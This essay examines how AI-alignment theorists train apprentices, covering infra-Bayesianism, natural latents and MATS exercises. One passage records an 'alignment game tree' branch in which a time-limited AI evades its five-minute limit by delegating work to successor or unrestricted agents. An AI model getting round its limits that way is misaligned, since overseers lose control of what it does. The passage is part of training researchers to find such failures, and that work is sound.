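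Worst-case reasoning helps most when something is predicting what the agent will do. In another of Gelb's examples, a very good predictor called Omega has two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer, and asks one of them. A right answer wins $1.10, a wrong one costs $1, and the player may decline to answer. Bob, a Bayesian, thinks he has an even chance on either question, so he expects to gain five cents. But Omega predicts his answers and asks him a question he would get wrong whenever there is one. Bob wins only if he would have been right on both, which has a probability of 1/4, so he loses 47.5 cents a round on average. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, assigns no probability to which question Omega will pick. She sees that every way of answering loses money in the worst case, so she declines.

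An apprentice can learn these examples in an afternoon, but the technical work goes beyond them. Kosoy told Filan that an agent can't simply update every distribution in the set separately when evidence arrives, because the updated agent may no longer want to follow the plan it made beforehand. She and Appel replaced the sets with more general mathematical objects that can be updated consistently. They later acknowledged that the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had published an equivalent rule in 1993, and that what was new in the later work was mainly combining such beliefs with the theory of how agents learn by acting. Kosoy had only vaguely heard of the existing work on sets of probabilities when she had the idea.

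A student needs a good deal of mathematics to follow all this. MATS listed theory of computation, probability theory, general topology and functional analysis as the background for Kosoy's group, with credit for seven other subjects, from control theory to type theory. On the same page, MATS referred applicants to David Matolcsi's critical review of infra-Bayesianism before they committed.

### How Kosoy trains people

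Shimi calls apprenticeship programmes an "accelerated PhD", which fits some of what Kosoy does, but her programme is closer to a short research post. A doctorate takes years and teaches people to prove theorems along the way. Kosoy has a few months, so she looks for people who already know how. The typical applicant she had in mind for 2025 was a doctoral student or postdoctoral researcher in mathematics or computer science. She did not ask for credentials, but she required experience of proving non-trivial original theorems, and said a strong candidate would have at least one publication, preprint or comparable piece of work.

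She tests for these skills directly. Applicants for 2025, like those for her MATS group, would have to solve mathematical problems, which she planned to send out in early April. Someone who had read widely about alignment but could not solve the problems would not get in.

Much of the teaching also happens before a project starts. Kosoy recorded the lectures she gave her MATS scholars in winter 2024 and posted them online with a reading list. Gergely Szucs and Alex Flint organised a course for people who lack the background, now available as *Lectures on statistical learning theory for alignment*, with notes, homework and recorded homework discussions. Statistical learning theory is the study of how much data a learner needs before its predictions become reliable. One reader of Kosoy's 2025 call had put off deciding whether to apply until after the course.

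Kosoy's 2025 plan is the fullest account of how she would run her own programme, although she had to cancel the programme for lack of money. It was to run from 31 May to 31 August, mostly online, with a two-week workshop in June where everyone would meet in Israel or Europe. Participants would receive a stipend, and Kosoy would mentor them much as she did at MATS. The best would be prime candidates for grants and jobs that she hoped to create.

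Participants would choose a project from Kosoy's list and decide whether to work alone or in a group. She at first gave no examples from the list, but added nine after a reader pointed out that applying took real effort and asked to see it. One was the "learnability of credal set decision rules". A credal set is a set of distributions like the one for the urn. An agent could use a decision rule other than looking at the worst case in the set, and a student might ask which of these rules still allow the agent to learn. Other topics included metacognitive agents, which reason about their own thinking, and a compositional version of control theory, which would analyze a large system by combining analyses of its parts.

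In a typical project, the participant would take an existing idea from the LTA and write a more detailed or rigorous explanation for the Alignment Forum, perhaps proving some basic results that later work would need. Someone who did this well would show that they could understand and extend Kosoy's ideas, but would give her little evidence about whether they could find a good question themselves. SERI hoped this ability would come later. In 2026 Kosoy offered projects of the same kind through PIBBSS.

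### From a mentor's draft to a published idea

Hannah Gabor's *Infra-Bayesian haggling* is a good example of such a project. Kosoy had a draft about what happens when several infra-Bayesian agents learn to play a repeated game against each other. Gabor, then a MATS scholar, expanded it into an account that others could follow.

In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, a player always scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, yet if both defect they get 1 point each when they could have had 2. Theorists would like to show that capable learning agents can avoid this outcome. Ordinary Bayesian theory is hard to apply here because each agent's world contains another agent as complicated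 as itself. Infra-Bayesianism allows an agent to hold partial hypotheses about its opponent.

Gabor describes a learning algorithm that arguably leads to *Pareto-optimal* outcomes, which means that no other outcome would be better for one player without being worse for another. In a simplified version, the agents lower their demands until those demands are compatible, like two people haggling over a price. Each agent starts with its most hopeful hypothesis, that it can get 3 points a round by defecting. Both defect and get 1, which refutes both hypotheses. Each then tries its next most hopeful hypothesis, that it can get 2 by cooperating. Both cooperate and get 2, so neither has any reason to change.

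A student would also soon run into a flaw in the simplified version. If one agent lowers its demand before the other, it cooperates against a defector and gets nothing. It may learn from this to defect again, and when its opponent finally tries cooperating, the opponent gets nothing either. A serious version has to handle these mismatches, and then more players and more complicated games.

Gabor published the piece on the Alignment Forum and recommended it especially to people looking for a research direction, so work from one apprenticeship can give another apprentice a place to start. In a later review posted with *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, the reviewer wrote that the ideas were new as far as they knew, though somewhat similar to earlier algorithms in which agents adjust their aspirations. The reviewer thought the ideas might be key to understanding how multiple agents interact, but said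 "the jury is still very much out". One claim the reviewer discussed was true for two players but unsettled for more.

A good apprenticeship project can end without a proof. Gabor made an idea clear enough for others to criticize, which is useful even though it remained open whether the idea was right. The topic also stayed on the agenda, and Kosoy's later funding proposal for CORAL names the interaction of multiple agents as one of the group's three main areas.

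Szucs, who posts as Yegreg and had taken part in a MATS research sprint, began with less than Gabor did. His *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* grew out of a question from Kosoy, who also contributed several of the core ideas. Quantum mechanics gives each possible history of the universe a number called an amplitude, and physicists disagree about what this implies about what exists. Szucs explained in a comment that a simple infra-Bayesian answer, in which an agent treats all the histories as a set and prepares for the worst one, fails because it ignores the amplitudes. Physicists usually turn the amplitudes into probabilities, but the result can depend on how one divides the universe into separate histories. Szucs instead asks which computations the universe is running and lets the agent care about those, however anyone describes the physics.

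Kosoy told Petillo that the project was a test case for her theory. If the LTA's account of agents and the world is good, it should clear up confusions it was not designed to address. An apprentice who applies a framework to a hard problem outside it can give the mentor evidence about the framework, which a more detailed explanation of an existing idea usually can't.

### Wentworth's agenda and the biased coin

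John Wentworth's natural abstractions agenda requires less machinery but also has definitions, theorems and open problems. It starts from the observation that different minds seem to end up with similar concepts. Babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have worked out most of the likely meanings before they heard it. Separately trained neural networks also seem to represent many things in similar ways. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one agent can be sure that its concepts have counterparts in another agent's mind.

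If you toss a coin of unknown bias 2,000 times, you can estimate the bias to within about 0.03 from either half of the tosses, because the error is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of tosses. The two halves therefore carry nearly the same information about the bias, a condition that Wentworth and Lorell call *redundancy*. Once you know the bias, the first thousand tosses don't help you predict the second thousand, because the bias accounts for everything the halves have in common. They call this condition *mediation*. A hidden variable that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. The temperature of a gas is another example. You can measure it from any reasonably large region, and once you know it, the detailed motions in two distant regions are nearly independent.

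Now suppose Alice thinks about the coin in terms of its bias, while Bob uses some other hidden variable that makes the same predictions. Bob's variable can be anything that accounts for everything the two halves share. The bias can be worked out from either half, so it is part of what they share, and Bob's variable must contain it. Alice's concept is therefore a function of Bob's, at least approximately, even if she knows nothing else about how he thinks.

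Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. Bob might use the first thousand tosses as his variable, or the second thousand, since either accounts for what the halves share. For Alice's concept to be recoverable from whatever variable Bob uses, it must therefore be recoverable from each half alone. This is the redundancy condition, so only natural latents have this guarantee.

They work through the size of the errors using a cruder quantity than the bias, which face came up more often in the first thousand tosses. Someone who has seen only the second thousand can nearly always tell, unless the coin is so close to fair that either face might have come out ahead. If all biases are initially equally likely, the chance that the bias is within 0.03 of one half is about 0.06, and in those cases the uncertainty is about one bit, the same as for a fair coin toss. The average uncertainty should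 therefore be around 0.06 bits, and a short computer program gives 0.058. Their theorem then guarantees that anyone who knows the true bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which face came up more often. They leave halving that bound to the reader.

The example shows the case for a framework at its best, because a newcomer can reproduce every step, compare the rough estimate with the exact figure, and try the exercise. But it does not show that the concepts people most want an AI to share with them are natural latents. Some things have no good natural latent. Two tosses of the coin have none, for example, because neither toss reveals much about the bias. The theorem also assumes that both agents make the same predictions about the relevant part of the world, and they would still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

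### Wentworth and Lorell as a pair

Wentworth's work with David Lorell is a slower kind of apprenticeship than a summer programme can offer. Kosoy's scholars bring drafts to a weekly call, whereas Wentworth and Lorell have worked together on the same mathematics since at least 2023. That year they published the first version of the theory of natural latents, which already included the coin.

In that version, redundancy meant only that one could ignore any *single* observation without losing much. For example, 999 rolls of a loaded die give almost the same estimate of its bias as 1,000 rolls. This condition is easy to satisfy, but the error bounds grow with the number of observations. *Calculating natural latents via resampling* addresses this weakness and gives a way to compute an approximate natural latent, with a limit on how much worse it can be than the best possible one. If the computed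 latent is poor, a researcher knows that no very good one exists and can stop looking. By September 2025 the pair had the theorem about Alice and Bob and a stricter definition, in which each part of the data must reveal the latent by itself.

An apprentice who stays with one problem for years can learn why its ideas change. In this agenda, the central definition changed because the old one gave weak results. Someone who joined for ten weeks would probably have seen only one of the two definitions, without the reasons for the change. Wentworth's estimate that he would need about a year to pass on his skills fits a long apprenticeship better than a summer cohort.

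The collaboration has also produced problems for other researchers to work on. One was to settle the conjecture that a natural latent involving some randomness can always be replaced by one that the data almost completely determine, with only a modest increase in error. Other researchers have posted partial results, some of which rule out ways the conjecture could fail. Like Kosoy's list, such problems let a mathematician start without having to invent an agenda.

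However, the partnership is hard to interpret as evidence for apprenticeship. *Natural Latents* does not specify which of its two authors had which idea, so it cannot show how much Lorell learned from Wentworth or what he could do alone. Pair work on this scale is also expensive, and it leaves the mentor little time for a second apprentice. The Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the research behind the paper.

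## Programmes that teach general method under a single mentor

In 2022 Wentworth also trained two groups through MATS. Although he had his own research agenda, natural abstractions, he spent most of the training weeks on general skills, so his teaching there fits neither Adam Shimi's model nor Vanessa Kosoy's.

### Where the information comes from

In *MATS Models*, Wentworth starts from the difficulty of searching for theories, since there are far too many to test one by one and only a tiny fraction are true or useful. If a theory amounts to the answers to a hundred yes-or-no questions about how something works, there are 2¹⁰⁰ candidates, or about 10³⁰. But a hundred pieces of evidence would be enough to single one out if each ruled out half of the remaining candidates. Each halving is one *bit* of information, and Wentworth thinks researchers should keep asking where their bits will come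 from.

Experiments are a rich source of bits, but experimenting blindly also runs into a combinatorial explosion. A system with 50 parts that can each be on or off has about 10¹⁵ states, too many to measure, so an experimenter needs some theory to pick the few measurements that would rule out many possibilities at once. Wentworth's model for this is the writer Jason Crawford's account of how the transistor was invented. The inventors noticed semiconductors behaving oddly, came up with a theory to explain it, built a device based on the theory, found that it didn't behave as they expected, and went back to theorising.

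None of this depends on natural abstractions, so Wentworth could teach it to people who might never work on his agenda. But his training gives experiments a larger part in a theorist's daily work than Kosoy's does.

### Teams of three

Few people are good at both theory and experiment, and fewer also write well. Wentworth therefore put his summer 2022 participants into teams of three: a theorist, an experimentalist and a "distillitator". Eli Tyre came up with the last word, which combines *distiller* (someone who explains difficult ideas clearly) and *facilitator*, for someone who could write up research and also help two people find the point their disagreement depends on. Wentworth thinks both tasks require the same skill of keeping a mental picture of what someone else means and repeatedly checking it with them.

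The distillitator is most useful when the theorist has only a vague idea. Wentworth credits Nate Soares of MIRI with the claim that at most two people can work together to turn such an idea into mathematics, and that the second must only facilitate. Programmers get a weak version of this help when they notice their own mistake while explaining a bug to a rubber duck. A good facilitator also asks for examples and repeats the idea back in different words, but never suggests solutions or objections, because someone else's idea can easily displace a half-formed one. Wentworth's facilitator waits until an idea is exact enough to criticise, whereas Shimi criticised ideas at Refine early and often.

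Wentworth limited groups to three people because a fourth usually ends up watching, and five people split into subgroups. Everyone was supposed to do some of everything, but the theorist had to make sure the mathematics got done when nobody else was doing it.

He found experimentalists easiest to recruit because machine learning experience shows on a CV. Distillitators could submit writing samples, but theorists were the hardest to recognise, partly because many explain themselves badly. Kosoy's mathematical problems are one way to identify theorists, but only those who can already prove things.

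### Exercises for a pair or a small group

The simplest exercise is called *prototypical examples*. Two people take the abstract of a technical paper from a field they don't know. After each sentence, one of them describes a specific thing the sentence could be about, guessing instead of looking terms up. The other complains that the example is too vague. Wentworth says that almost nobody complains enough. His autumn group started with Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which says that any continuous map from a disk to itself leaves at least one point where it was. For example, rotating the disk by a quarter turn leaves the centre in place, and shrinking it to half its size towards a point on the rim leaves that point in place. A reader can then test the next sentence against both cases. The pair can then do the same with an argument that one of them explains aloud.

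*Framing* runs in the other direction, from a concept to examples. Participants look for three stable equilibria unlike any they have thought of before, and use the concept to find something interesting about each. Supermarket queues might qualify, since shoppers leave long queues for short ones until the lengths even out, while a marble at the bottom of a bowl is too familiar. Thinking of the queues as a stable equilibrium, a participant might ask how large a rush they can absorb. The exercise also works with information channels, competition or agents. Wentworth thinks the main reason people fail to use mathematics they know is that they don't notice where it applies, and that unusual cases also show which parts of a concept are essential.

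In the *conjecture workshop*, one person turns an intuition into a mathematical claim while one or two others ask questions. Wentworth had run it three times at meetups before he used it at MATS. His write-up, *Conjecture Workshop*, allows about an hour and rules out any attempt to prove or disprove the claim. The group only needs to make it exact enough that somebody could. If the claim turns out to be trivially true or false, they have probably left out part of the intuition. The later version has five steps:

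1. Tell a concrete story. Wentworth's example is a party, for which ten people who could be doing all sorts of things must end up in one room on one night.
2. Make a claim about the story. All ten invitations must give the same time and place, or the party fails.
3. Make the claim general. To steer part of the world into a small set of outcomes, a system must take actions that "point in the same direction". The facilitator has the speaker repeat this slowly, names each thing it mentions and asks what kind of thing it is.
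4. Write it in mathematics. Let P′ be a probability distribution over states of the world in which the party happens, and let X be the state that results from an action. Many of the actions must then come near the top of the available options on E[log P′(X)], the average log-probability that P′ gives to the result.
5. "Wiggle" the example. Change a detail and see whether the mathematics responds as the story does. Changing the date on all ten invitations should leave the claim intact, for instance, while changing it on five should not.

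Whenever something is still vague, the pair go back to the first step.

Using *existing evidence* takes little effort and can yield useful information. The group takes a claim and asks what everyone would already have seen if it were true. The autumn participants did this with alignment strategies by looking for the closest thing in ordinary life. One strategy is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. This resembles a jury trial, and since juries often get things wrong, Wentworth counts the comparison against debate. It also raises the question of how reliable debate needs to be, because the failures of juries are damning only if debate has to be much more reliable than a court.

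In *fast experiment design*, participants look for quick ways to probe an idea. An experiment that only tests whether a hypothesis is true yields at most one bit, so Wentworth asks for a way of looking at the system that would answer the question and might also reveal other things. Suppose someone suspects that a neural network passes all its information through a single channel. A matrix can describe how the network's outputs respond to its inputs, and the matrix's singular values measure how strongly it stretches each of several directions. If one value is large and the rest are tiny, the suspicion was right. Two large values would mean two channels, and values that decline slowly would mean the question was badly posed. This exercise is the hardest to run without Wentworth, who says it depended heavily on his feedback.

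### One branch of an alignment game tree

The *alignment game tree* applies the other skills to alignment itself. Two or three people open a shared document, and one lists as many ways to align an AI as possible. The others write under each one how it would fail, the first person adds a patch, and the others try to break the patch. Covering many proposals matters more than following any one to the end. Wentworth compares the game to Paul Christiano's research method, which was on Refine's reading list. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, a discussion of that method, divides it into an early game, when plans and objections are informal, and a late game, when both are formal. A newcomer can therefore start playing without much mathematics.

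*Alignment Game Tree*, a document that records one such game, has a branch about an AI built for a single limited task. The proposal is to give the AI five minutes and few resources so that it can't do much harm. The first objection is that the AI could delegate the job to another five-minute agent, which delegates it to a third and so on forever, or to an agent with no limits at all.

The players tried three patches. The first was to ban successor agents or put the same limits on them, but they noted that this requires a rigorous definition of a successor. It is hard to say, for example, whether a program left running overnight counts as one, or a person whom the AI has persuaded to finish the work. The second was to confine the AI so that its computing power really is limited. The third was to make the AI truly value finishing within five minutes, so that anything a helper achieved would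 score worse. The players found a flaw in the third patch too. It requires a rigorous definition of what it means for an AI to care about finishing in five minutes, and they suspected that this is as hard as aligning the AI in the first place.

The branch began with a timer, which any engineer can build, and ended with a question about what an AI wants. Other branches in the document end with similar questions. Two proposals were to train a model on human values learned from data and to give an AI a "human values shard", a cluster of learned habits that favours human values. The players asked how anyone would know that the training had worked or that the shard had formed.

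When the document becomes unmanageable, the players look for failures of this kind that recur across branches. Wentworth calls these taut constraints and regards them as the core problems. He hopes the game will help newcomers find them sooner, especially ontology identification, the subproblem he works on himself. The exercise teaches a general habit, but Wentworth, who invented it, also has a view about which problem players should reach. The *Alignment Game Tree* players came close to his subproblem without anyone giving it to them, though they were probably playing as part of a course he had designed.

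In the summer, about 15 people built one tree as a giant nested list. Wentworth found the chaos delightful, but many participants complained that they couldn't manage it. By the autumn, people were playing in groups of two or three.

### The summer and autumn versions of 2022

The summer training took up three weeks of a three-month programme. Afterwards, Wentworth reported that people got a lot out of doing each workshop once, but he had no idea how often they should repeat them or whether the skills would last.

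The autumn version ran for six weeks and met online four days a week, usually for about an hour, for a total of perhaps thirty hours. A participant, Rohan, described every day of it in *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*.

| Week | What the group did | What helped Rohan | What went less well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Introductions | Disagreements about alignment, a game tree, two puzzles | Predicting where a ball from a ramp would land | Inventing programs for an infinitely fast computer |
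| 2. Experiments | Analysis of a small neural network | Noticing a gap in his own skills | Both sessions of analysis |
| 3. Writing | An article about a difficult mathematical topic | Choosing the topic, and hearing what a reader pictured | He did not finish the article |
| 4. Theory | Definitions, framing, the conjecture workshop | Defining the "boundary" of an agent | Finding a suitable conjecture |
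| 5. Strategy | A second game tree, existing evidence, imaginary instruments | Writing down everything he knew about alignment | Inventing instruments, and finding analogies for some strategies |
| 6. Plans | Research priorities, feedback, questions to Wentworth | Examining his priorities, and the answers to his questions | His plan was too vague to get the most out of feedback |

The exercises that worked best for Rohan gave him something definite to start from. For the writing week, Wentworth told participants to choose a piece of mathematics in which they knew what every word meant but hadn't yet grasped the whole idea. Rohan quickly thought of several. In the theory week, after everyone had read an essay by Andrew Critch on why boundaries would be a useful concept, groups had ten minutes to define a boundary mathematically. The participants then picked one group's definition, made it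 more precise, looked for mistakes in it and asked what would go wrong if people relied on it. Rohan had never thought of trying this and found it surprisingly feasible.

The exercises that went badly for Rohan mostly required knowledge he did not have. To play the game tree quickly, he needed to know a range of proposals and their weaknesses. The exercise with an infinitely fast computer was supposed to remove practical obstacles and expose conceptual ones, but he had no idea how to begin the programs, so he never reached either kind. In the experiment week, participants trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and then had to work out which changes to its internal settings affected its behaviour most. Rohan and some others did not get far. Wentworth replied that he had since recorded lectures on the linear algebra they had lacked, and agreed that many exercises needed more time.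 Another participant remembered struggling with the same exercises.

Rohan's account is only one person's, written soon after the course, but it is useful evidence because he recorded the failures while he remembered them and because he liked the programme overall. He guessed that Wentworth stressed some of these skills more than other researchers would. He also thought that much of the feedback session's value came from learning what Wentworth finds interesting, so even a course in general method can teach people to imitate a mentor's judgement.

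Wentworth thought he had got only one workshop fundamentally wrong, the one on conjectures. Rohan enjoyed it, but couldn't think of a good conjecture and used a statement that made little sense. Wentworth explained that a conjecture usually needs two sets of properties, one that is assumed and one that follows from it. Brouwer's theorem assumes that a continuous map takes a disk to itself, and concludes that some point stays where it was. Many people in the autumn group produced the equivalent of a definition of "continuous" and stopped there, so they had no claim to prove. People at his earlier workshops had given unusually positive feedback, but they had needed quite different help, so an exercise that works well for one group may need redesigning for the next.

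### What a year would add

Wentworth's estimate of about a year included time for two things that three months did not include, one of which was learning technical knowledge. He thought people could in principle get 80% of the value of that knowledge from framing exercises on all the relevant concepts, but somebody would first have to study those subjects the long way and write the exercises.

The other was practice on what he calls Hard Problems. He had spent at least a month on each of several, including the Collatz conjecture, a fast method for factoring whole numbers, and beating the financial markets. The aim must be to solve the problem outright, not just to make progress on it. Someone who works this way soon learns to guess roughly what an answer should be before starting a long calculation, and to look early for signs of being on the wrong track. They also have to take seriously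 the possibility of solving something that stumped everybody else, though they will probably fail.

Five such months would last longer than the main part of any MATS programme and might leave nothing to present at the end. AFFINE's founders similarly say that short programmes reward work people can finish. But Wentworth's estimate is a guess, and he had not run the year-long version.

### Leventov's letter and the T-model

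Rohan got six weeks of method because he was in Wentworth's stream. Between the winter 2022–23 and summer 2023 cohorts, Roman Leventov, a software engineer turned alignment researcher, argued in *An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers* that MATS should teach everyone more method. Leventov wrote that alignment researchers, especially independent ones, need to be unusually good at the philosophy of science. The field has no paradigm, and because it deals with human values, researchers have to combine science with philosophy. Laboratories can partly compensate by running experiments, which independent researchers usually cannot afford.

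University students are supposed to absorb good scientific judgement from their supervisors. Leventov thought this worked poorly even over several years, because it depends so much on the supervisor, and would work worse in a programme of a few months. He therefore asked the programme to add seminars on the philosophy, methods and strategy of research. Among the last cohort's seminars, he found only two that came close to these subjects: a debate on how much to invest in interpretability, and a session on technical writing.

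One reader objected that engineering already teaches people to think concretely, and that software engineers can run experiments so quickly that it is hard for them to stay wrong. Leventov, who had spent ten years building databases and distributed systems, answered that theorists would learn more from reading about other people's mistakes than from years of making their own. Wentworth's exercises are based on the opposite assumption, since he has people practise a skill instead of hearing about it. Rohan's six weeks can't show which approach works better, because nobody taught a similar group through lectures.

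Ryan Kidd, who directed MATS, replied that it was already doing much of what the letter asked. MATS worked from what he called the *T-model of research*, which has three parts:

- **Breadth** means reviewing the literature, building up a toolbox of ideas from many subjects and noticing gaps.
- **Depth** means forming hypotheses that one can test, carrying out the research and setting checkpoints at which to reconsider it.
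- **Originality** means working out how AI might cause a catastrophe, reasoning backwards to something useful to do now, and generating and discarding many ideas.

Kidd's methods for originality included imagining unlimited computing power and playing Christiano's game of building and breaking proposals. Wentworth had turned both into exercises. MATS taught the three parts through mentors, seminars, workshops, and support staff who met scholars individually. The staff kept these conversations separate from the evaluation of scholars, and *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns* explains that scholars could therefore bring them problems they would not take to a mentor. Mentors had the final say over training in their own streams and the general curriculum was optional, so how much method a scholar learned still depended partly on the stream.

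Leventov welcomed this but objected to the third part. He had cited Shimi on why alignment is so hard to study but rejected Shimi's conclusion that the field needs far more approaches. Given limited time and money, he thought the right number was "probably 5-7, or even smaller". He argued that developers will have to apply several approaches at once, each covering part of what people value. In his view, more than three or four would cover nearly everything, and the choice would matter little as long as the science was sound. He therefore thought researchers should improve the approaches that already have some momentum. He wanted as much originality as possible in related areas, such as information security and how to govern a world with advanced AI.

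The weak point is the assumption that the approaches have different gaps. If they all relied on human judges, for example, and those judges could not follow what a very capable system was planning, a seventh approach of the same kind would add nothing. Shimi worried that existing approaches may share such gaps without anyone noticing. Nobody can yet measure how fully a set of approaches covers what people value, so the figure of five to seven is a judgement with little evidence behind it.

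Kidd answered that MATS did not aim to maximise originality either. It taught all three parts because good original work draws on wide knowledge, technical depth and careful thinking about evidence. But he disagreed with Shimi less than Leventov did, and saw some chance that alignment would need a radically new paradigm.

Teaching general method and increasing the number of research agendas are separate aims. Shimi taught the philosophy of science so that people would start new agendas. Leventov wanted MATS to teach the same subject to people who would mostly develop a few existing agendas. Wentworth taught people to generate their own ideas but hoped that many of them would arrive at the same subproblem.

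Leventov also expected AI systems to produce much of the future alignment research, and concluded that programmes should train people more to find faults in research than to produce it. Kidd doubted that the two abilities are so distinct. The game tree trains both, since each player may have to defend a proposal in one branch and attack one in the next.

### Method at MATS in 2026

The third part of the T-model has changed names more than once. *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns* calls it epistemology. The later *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem* calls it *taste*, meaning good judgement about which first steps to take, which assumptions to question and when to give up on a line of research. Someone can have excellent taste without ever starting an agenda.

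By 2026, most of the method teaching was individual. MATS's *Autumn 2026* describes research managers who meet most fellows every week to help with strategy and get stuck projects moving. The programme also runs workshops on parts of the research process. Halfway through, fellows write a report explaining what danger their project addresses, how it would reduce that danger and what they will produce. *Applying to MATS* (2026) warns that the programme is a poor fit for people who mainly want structured coursework.

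Theorists need to know a good deal of research method before they join a programme. MATS lists independence as essential for its theory track because the questions are open-ended and fellows must direct their own work. Abram Demski judges applicants to his agent foundations stream roughly by their philosophical skill multiplied by their mathematical skill. A strong mathematician with no philosophical skill might prove theorems well but struggle to see which assumptions and theorems are worth the effort. For the cohort that starts in January 2027, MATS uses a standard assessment of research taste only in the empirical track. Theory applicants go straight to individual streams, where mentors judge their taste.

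In 2026, the programme most like Wentworth's training weeks was outside theoretical alignment. Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of AI models at Google DeepMind, began his summer 2026 stream with five weeks of online exploration in February and March. According to Ha (2025), about 32 people would take part and about eight of them would go on to twelve weeks of in-person research. The exploration phase therefore also served to select people for the research phase.

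## Whether learning one framework first limits later thinking

In the summer of 2022, Wentworth's trainees spent two days learning to predict his objections to their ideas, and a third day doing the same for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI. They were deliberately studying a mentor's judgement, whereas Shimi feared that newcomers absorb a mentor's assumptions without noticing. When Wentworth described the exercise online, several readers asked what else the trainees might be learning.

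### Shoulder advisors

*Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* (2022) argues that newcomers need help to get past the weak plans they usually begin with. In it, John Wentworth mentions an exercise meant to give trainees a *shoulder advisor*, an imagined version of a real person whom they can consult when that person isn't there. He normally said little about the content of trainees' ideas because he didn't want them to get used to deferring to him. But for the few days of the exercise he gave intensive feedback, and told them the feedback was meant to build a "John model" in their heads.

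Wentworth considers it a common mistake for a trainee to rely on a plan that works unless the AI finds one particular loophole, on the assumption that it probably won't. The loophole is usually one example of a broad class of surprises, and a new field always brings some surprise that nobody foresaw, so a plan that can't survive one will fail. A trainee with a good "shoulder John" (a mental model of Wentworth) would think of this objection unprompted and start repairing the plan. However, the exercise was demanding, and Wentworth advised most groups against copying it.

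The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit replied that the most important part might be keeping the advisor at a distance from one's own thinking. He suspected that too many people had trained a shoulder Eliezer, and that this had on average harmed the field by pushing them into a crude version of Yudkowsky's *ontology*, his basic picture of what the problem is. Yudkowsky presumably remembers which problems led him to each concept and could drop one that stopped being useful, which someone who has only learned to predict his verdicts can't do.

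Radford Neal, a statistician, worried that some standard objections to newcomers' ideas might be wrong. He imagined a newcomer who proposes idea A and hears why it fails, then proposes B and hears why that fails, and so on until they reach an idea Q that nobody has considered. But the argument against B may be wrong, and the field may need someone to spot the error. A newcomer used to hearing a mentor dismiss ideas is unlikely to look for it. Neal thought people question a dismissal more easily when they read it in a paper than when they hear it from a mentor in person.

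Other researchers disputed some of Wentworth's dismissals at the time. He counted "train an AI to help with aligning AI" among the bad ideas. Hubinger, the first MATS mentor, answered that its variants were reasonable directions, though each was an entire research topic and nobody yet knew how to make any of them work. Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, thought the field rejected ideas too quickly and often for the wrong reasons. For example, nobody had clearly explained to him why rewarding an AI for making people smile was *bound* to fail, and not just a terrible idea that would probably fail.

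Wentworth replied to Pope that nobody can prove such things in a field without a paradigm, so most people should drop whatever looks unlikely to work, while one or two might pursue it so that the field doesn't rely entirely on the same judgement. This policy is sensible when people judge independently. But if a dozen trainees consult the same shoulder advisor, they will tend to drop the same ideas, and nobody may pursue them.

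### What the trainees' disagreements show

Wentworth told Neal that Neal had misread the proposal. In Wentworth's view, trainees should mostly look for the holes in their own plans, with peers they don't hesitate to question, and turn to experienced people only occasionally. He told Kulveit that he had chosen the shoulder-advisor framing to keep his model of the problem separate from the trainees' own models, and that he thought it had worked. In several conversations, when he disagreed with a participant, the participant answered that their mental model of him had predicted this, so they knew his view and still held a different one.

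These conversations are decent evidence against simple deference, at least for the people involved. They are much weaker evidence about ontology, and Wentworth called them only "adjacent" to what Kulveit had asked about. Two people can disagree about an answer while sharing every concept in the question. A trainee and Wentworth might argue over whether an AI will keep its goals as it becomes more capable, while both assume it has goals. The John model would correctly predict Wentworth's side of the argument, and neither person would have reason to notice the assumption.

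Someone who learns what Wentworth finds interesting, as Rohan did in the autumn course, may also be influenced more subtly, by adopting those interests while rejecting many of his conclusions. Wentworth had only his impressions from conversation. A better test would be to have trainees describe the alignment problem in their own words before and after the programme, then check whether strangers could tell from the descriptions who had trained whom.

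### A dissenter inside infra-Bayesianism

Towards the end of his three and a half months in Kosoy's MATS group, David Matolcsi wrote *A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism*, which appeared on 28 February 2023, according to the list of posts in LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism*. He had studied pure mathematics and had applied to Kosoy because her agenda was the closest to what he knew. He later thought this was a poor way to choose a subject, and compared himself to a man with a hammer, desperate for nails. He had met other mathematicians who chose infra-Bayesianism for the same reason, so their options had narrowed before they had a mentor.

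Matolcsi's broadest criticism concerned the theory's purpose. Kosoy studies idealised agents in the hope that real AI systems will roughly approximate them. Matolcsi used chess to illustrate this hope. Nobody can describe in detail how Garry Kasparov's brain works, but it is easy to prove that a perfect player never falls for the four-move trap called scholar's mate, and Kasparov plays well enough that the conclusion applies to him too. Matolcsi doubted that the first dangerous AIs would be close enough to any ideal for this to work. He imagined one about as capable as Napoleon and the nuclear physicist Edward Teller combined, with an immense ability to copy itself. British generals trying to predict Napoleon, or his schoolteacher trying to raise him to be peaceful, needed to know only that he had goals and beliefs and usually acted on them. A better theory of ideal agents would not have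 helped them.

Matolcsi also asked how far infra-Bayesianism had repaired the known weaknesses of AIXI:

| Weakness of AIXI | Matolcsi's verdict on infra-Bayesianism in early 2023 |
|---|---|
| It needs impossible amounts of computation and learns extremely slowly | The theory does not yet try to fix this |
| It can't find out which actions are fatal without trying them | This needs a separate theory, which Kosoy had only begun to consider |
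| Its hypotheses may leave out the true world | An improvement, but of uncertain size |
| It does badly when something predicts its choices | The theory handles this well |

He considered fatal actions the most serious of these weaknesses. He found many definitions and some conjectures, but very few attractive properties that had been proved for infra-Bayesian agents and could not be proved for AIXI. He still thought the output was impressive for two people working for a few years.

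His strongest objection was to infra-Bayesian physicalism, the part of the theory that Szucs later applied to quantum mechanics. Such an agent cares about which computations the universe runs, but under a mathematical rule called the *monotonicity principle*, it cannot assign a negative value to any of them. If someone offers the agent an ice cream in return for creating a hell, it accepts, because it values the ice cream and cannot count the suffering as bad.

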